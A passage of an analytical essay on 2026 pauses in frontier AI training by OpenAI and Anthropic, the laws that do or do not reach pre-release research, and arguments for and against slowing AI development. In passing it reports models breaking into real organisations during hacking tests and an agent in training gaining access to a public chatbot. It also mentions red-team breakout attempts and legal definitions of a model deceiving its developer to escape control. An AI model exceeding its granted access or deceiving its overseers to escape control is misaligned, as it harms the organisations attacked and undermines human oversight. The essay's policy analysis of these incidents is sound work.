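The companies have also stopped some work without waiting for a threshold on research. OpenAI was the first to do so. For two weeks, it paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking.

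Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The company had already disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during such tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also decided not to release a stronger internal model, known as Model 2, but did not slow development more broadly.

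OpenAI's second pause, in September, was wider, covering the training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, connects it to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent in training got access to a public chatbot. Training seems to have resumed by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the new rules. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that the company can find the gaps. A model must also pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before release.

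On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* (in French). Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. Freedom Bunker's unsympathetic article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

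| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in, and Astra's hacking ability | Some reinforcement learning | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Followed break-ins by its own models | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Security incidents, including an agent that reached a chatbot | Training and testing of the most capable models | Training without live internet access |
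| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Planned start in January, unless extended |

None of these pauses stopped candidate research, because staff could go on developing ideas and using models they already had. Three of the four came after something had gone wrong, so they are better evidence that companies react to accidents than that they stop in time to prevent them. The November delay is the exception, but it lasted only six weeks, and Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices take two years to prepare.

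Still, the pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for companies to stop at all. OpenAI stopped training its best models while its rivals continued, and accepted the competitive disadvantage.

### Whether laws reach research before release

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates products. Article 2 exempts models that exist only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

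The Act does cover some models before release. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But the Act's preamble says that these duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore argue that the rules do not cover a model it keeps for its own research, though if the model helped to build a product, a regulator could reply that its use was essential.

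California's law on frontier models, SB 53, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of such risks, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

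These are reporting duties, and neither state requires a developer to get permission before training a model or using one to develop its successor. It's also unclear whether an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of that definition requires death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

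None of the three laws would have covered the research that introduced the transformer. The experiments in "Attention Is All You Need" used 250,000 times less compute than the European limit and 2.5 million times less than the Californian one. This is hardly a defect in laws meant to manage dangerous models, because the paper didn't produce one. But under these laws, no government would hear about the next such idea until somebody used it in a huge training run.

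The more important gap is between the start of training and release, when a model can already speed up research. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the American and British AI institutes tested models only before outside release and had no way to track models that companies used internally. California now gets summaries, but the companies write these themselves, and they don't replace testing.

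### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for a way to slow AI development. IFP breaks the letter's argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. IFP finds some empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but thinks people understand much less about how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still supports some preparation.

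Preparing to slow AI research is less disruptive than slowing it. A government could learn how to verify what companies are training, and pass a law allowing it to intervene, without stopping anyone yet. It could then halt research more quickly if that became necessary. The risk is that a government with the power to stop AI research will use it too readily.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the proposal as having three steps: outside evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees, rules on the pace of AI from democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump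 opposed it.

The second essay proposes a law that would, in part, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic already requires any new model that advances the frontier to wait 14 days before working on future models, except on safety. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

The earlier model of an intelligence explosion supports the comparison. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of one year, ten doublings take 3.3 years, and the tenth takes only 16 days. If each doubling needs one new model, and each model has to wait 90 days, ten doublings take about 5.8 years, and the tenth takes 106 days. Infinitely many doublings could no longer fit into a few years, because each would take at least 90 days. The 14-day rule would add less than five months to the original 3.3 years, but would nearly double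 the length of the tenth doubling.

A waiting period therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if progress starts to accelerate out of control. Some research could still continue during the wait, because companies could use the previous model for it until the new one was allowed. Companies might also argue about what counts as a new model, especially if they update their models every week.

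### Lost benefits

Critics of a slowdown say it would deprive people of the benefits of AI. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball gives examples of abilities that have both harmful and beneficial uses. A model that can design dangerous chemicals can also design new materials, and a hostile government might already know about the software flaws that a model finds. Ball expects advanced biology to revolutionize medicine fairly soon.

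The benefits lost to a short delay are easy to exaggerate. If AI would bring 50 years of steady benefits, a six-week delay loses about 0.2% of them. If a catastrophe would destroy all the benefits, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of one by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to reduce it by more than 20 points. This comparison leaves out people who die of a disease during the delay but would otherwise have lived to see the cure, and for them the loss is total. Amodei, who became interested in AI because he hoped it would help find treatments, still rejects a full stop, partly because of such benefits.

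Ball's stronger objection is that safety also depends on AI. Companies use models to monitor other models, improve security and do alignment research, so a ban on using AI to improve AI could make the next systems more dangerous. Anthropic's exemption for safety work partly addresses this. But Ball points out that interpretability and alignment research can make models more capable, so a company could do a lot of ordinary research under the exemption. He would prefer embedded evaluators, safety audits and public reports of worrying incidents, including those that did no harm.

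### Rivals and regulators

A company that slows down alone may give the lead to a less careful competitor. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay. InfoCom reports that OpenAI makes a similar complaint about its own pause, saying it has to make such choices without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards.

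This is a good argument for common rules but a weaker one against slowing down at all. If every American company had to wait 90 days, none would fall behind the others. Chinese companies could still catch up unless they agreed to wait too, and each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested missile treaties as a loose model but has given few specifics. Missiles are large enough for inspectors to count, but a research programme would be harder to check because it can run on the same computers as a chatbot.

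Some people doubt that the companies are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic has since delayed a model to its own disadvantage, which counts against his view. But the company chose both the length of the delay and the standard for ending it.

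Others fear the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that only rich companies will be able to afford to follow the rules, which will protect them from newcomers. This is a real danger with any agency that can extend a waiting period at its discretion. Fixed time limits and a right of appeal would reduce it. Applying the law only to the largest training runs would exempt most start-ups, although one that grew large enough would still face rules its rivals had helped to write.

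People who expect superintelligence to be lethal have the opposite complaint. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and says that by racing to build superintelligence, the company encourages everyone else to race too. Amodei admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks it is worth it because competitors copy the leader's good practices. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.
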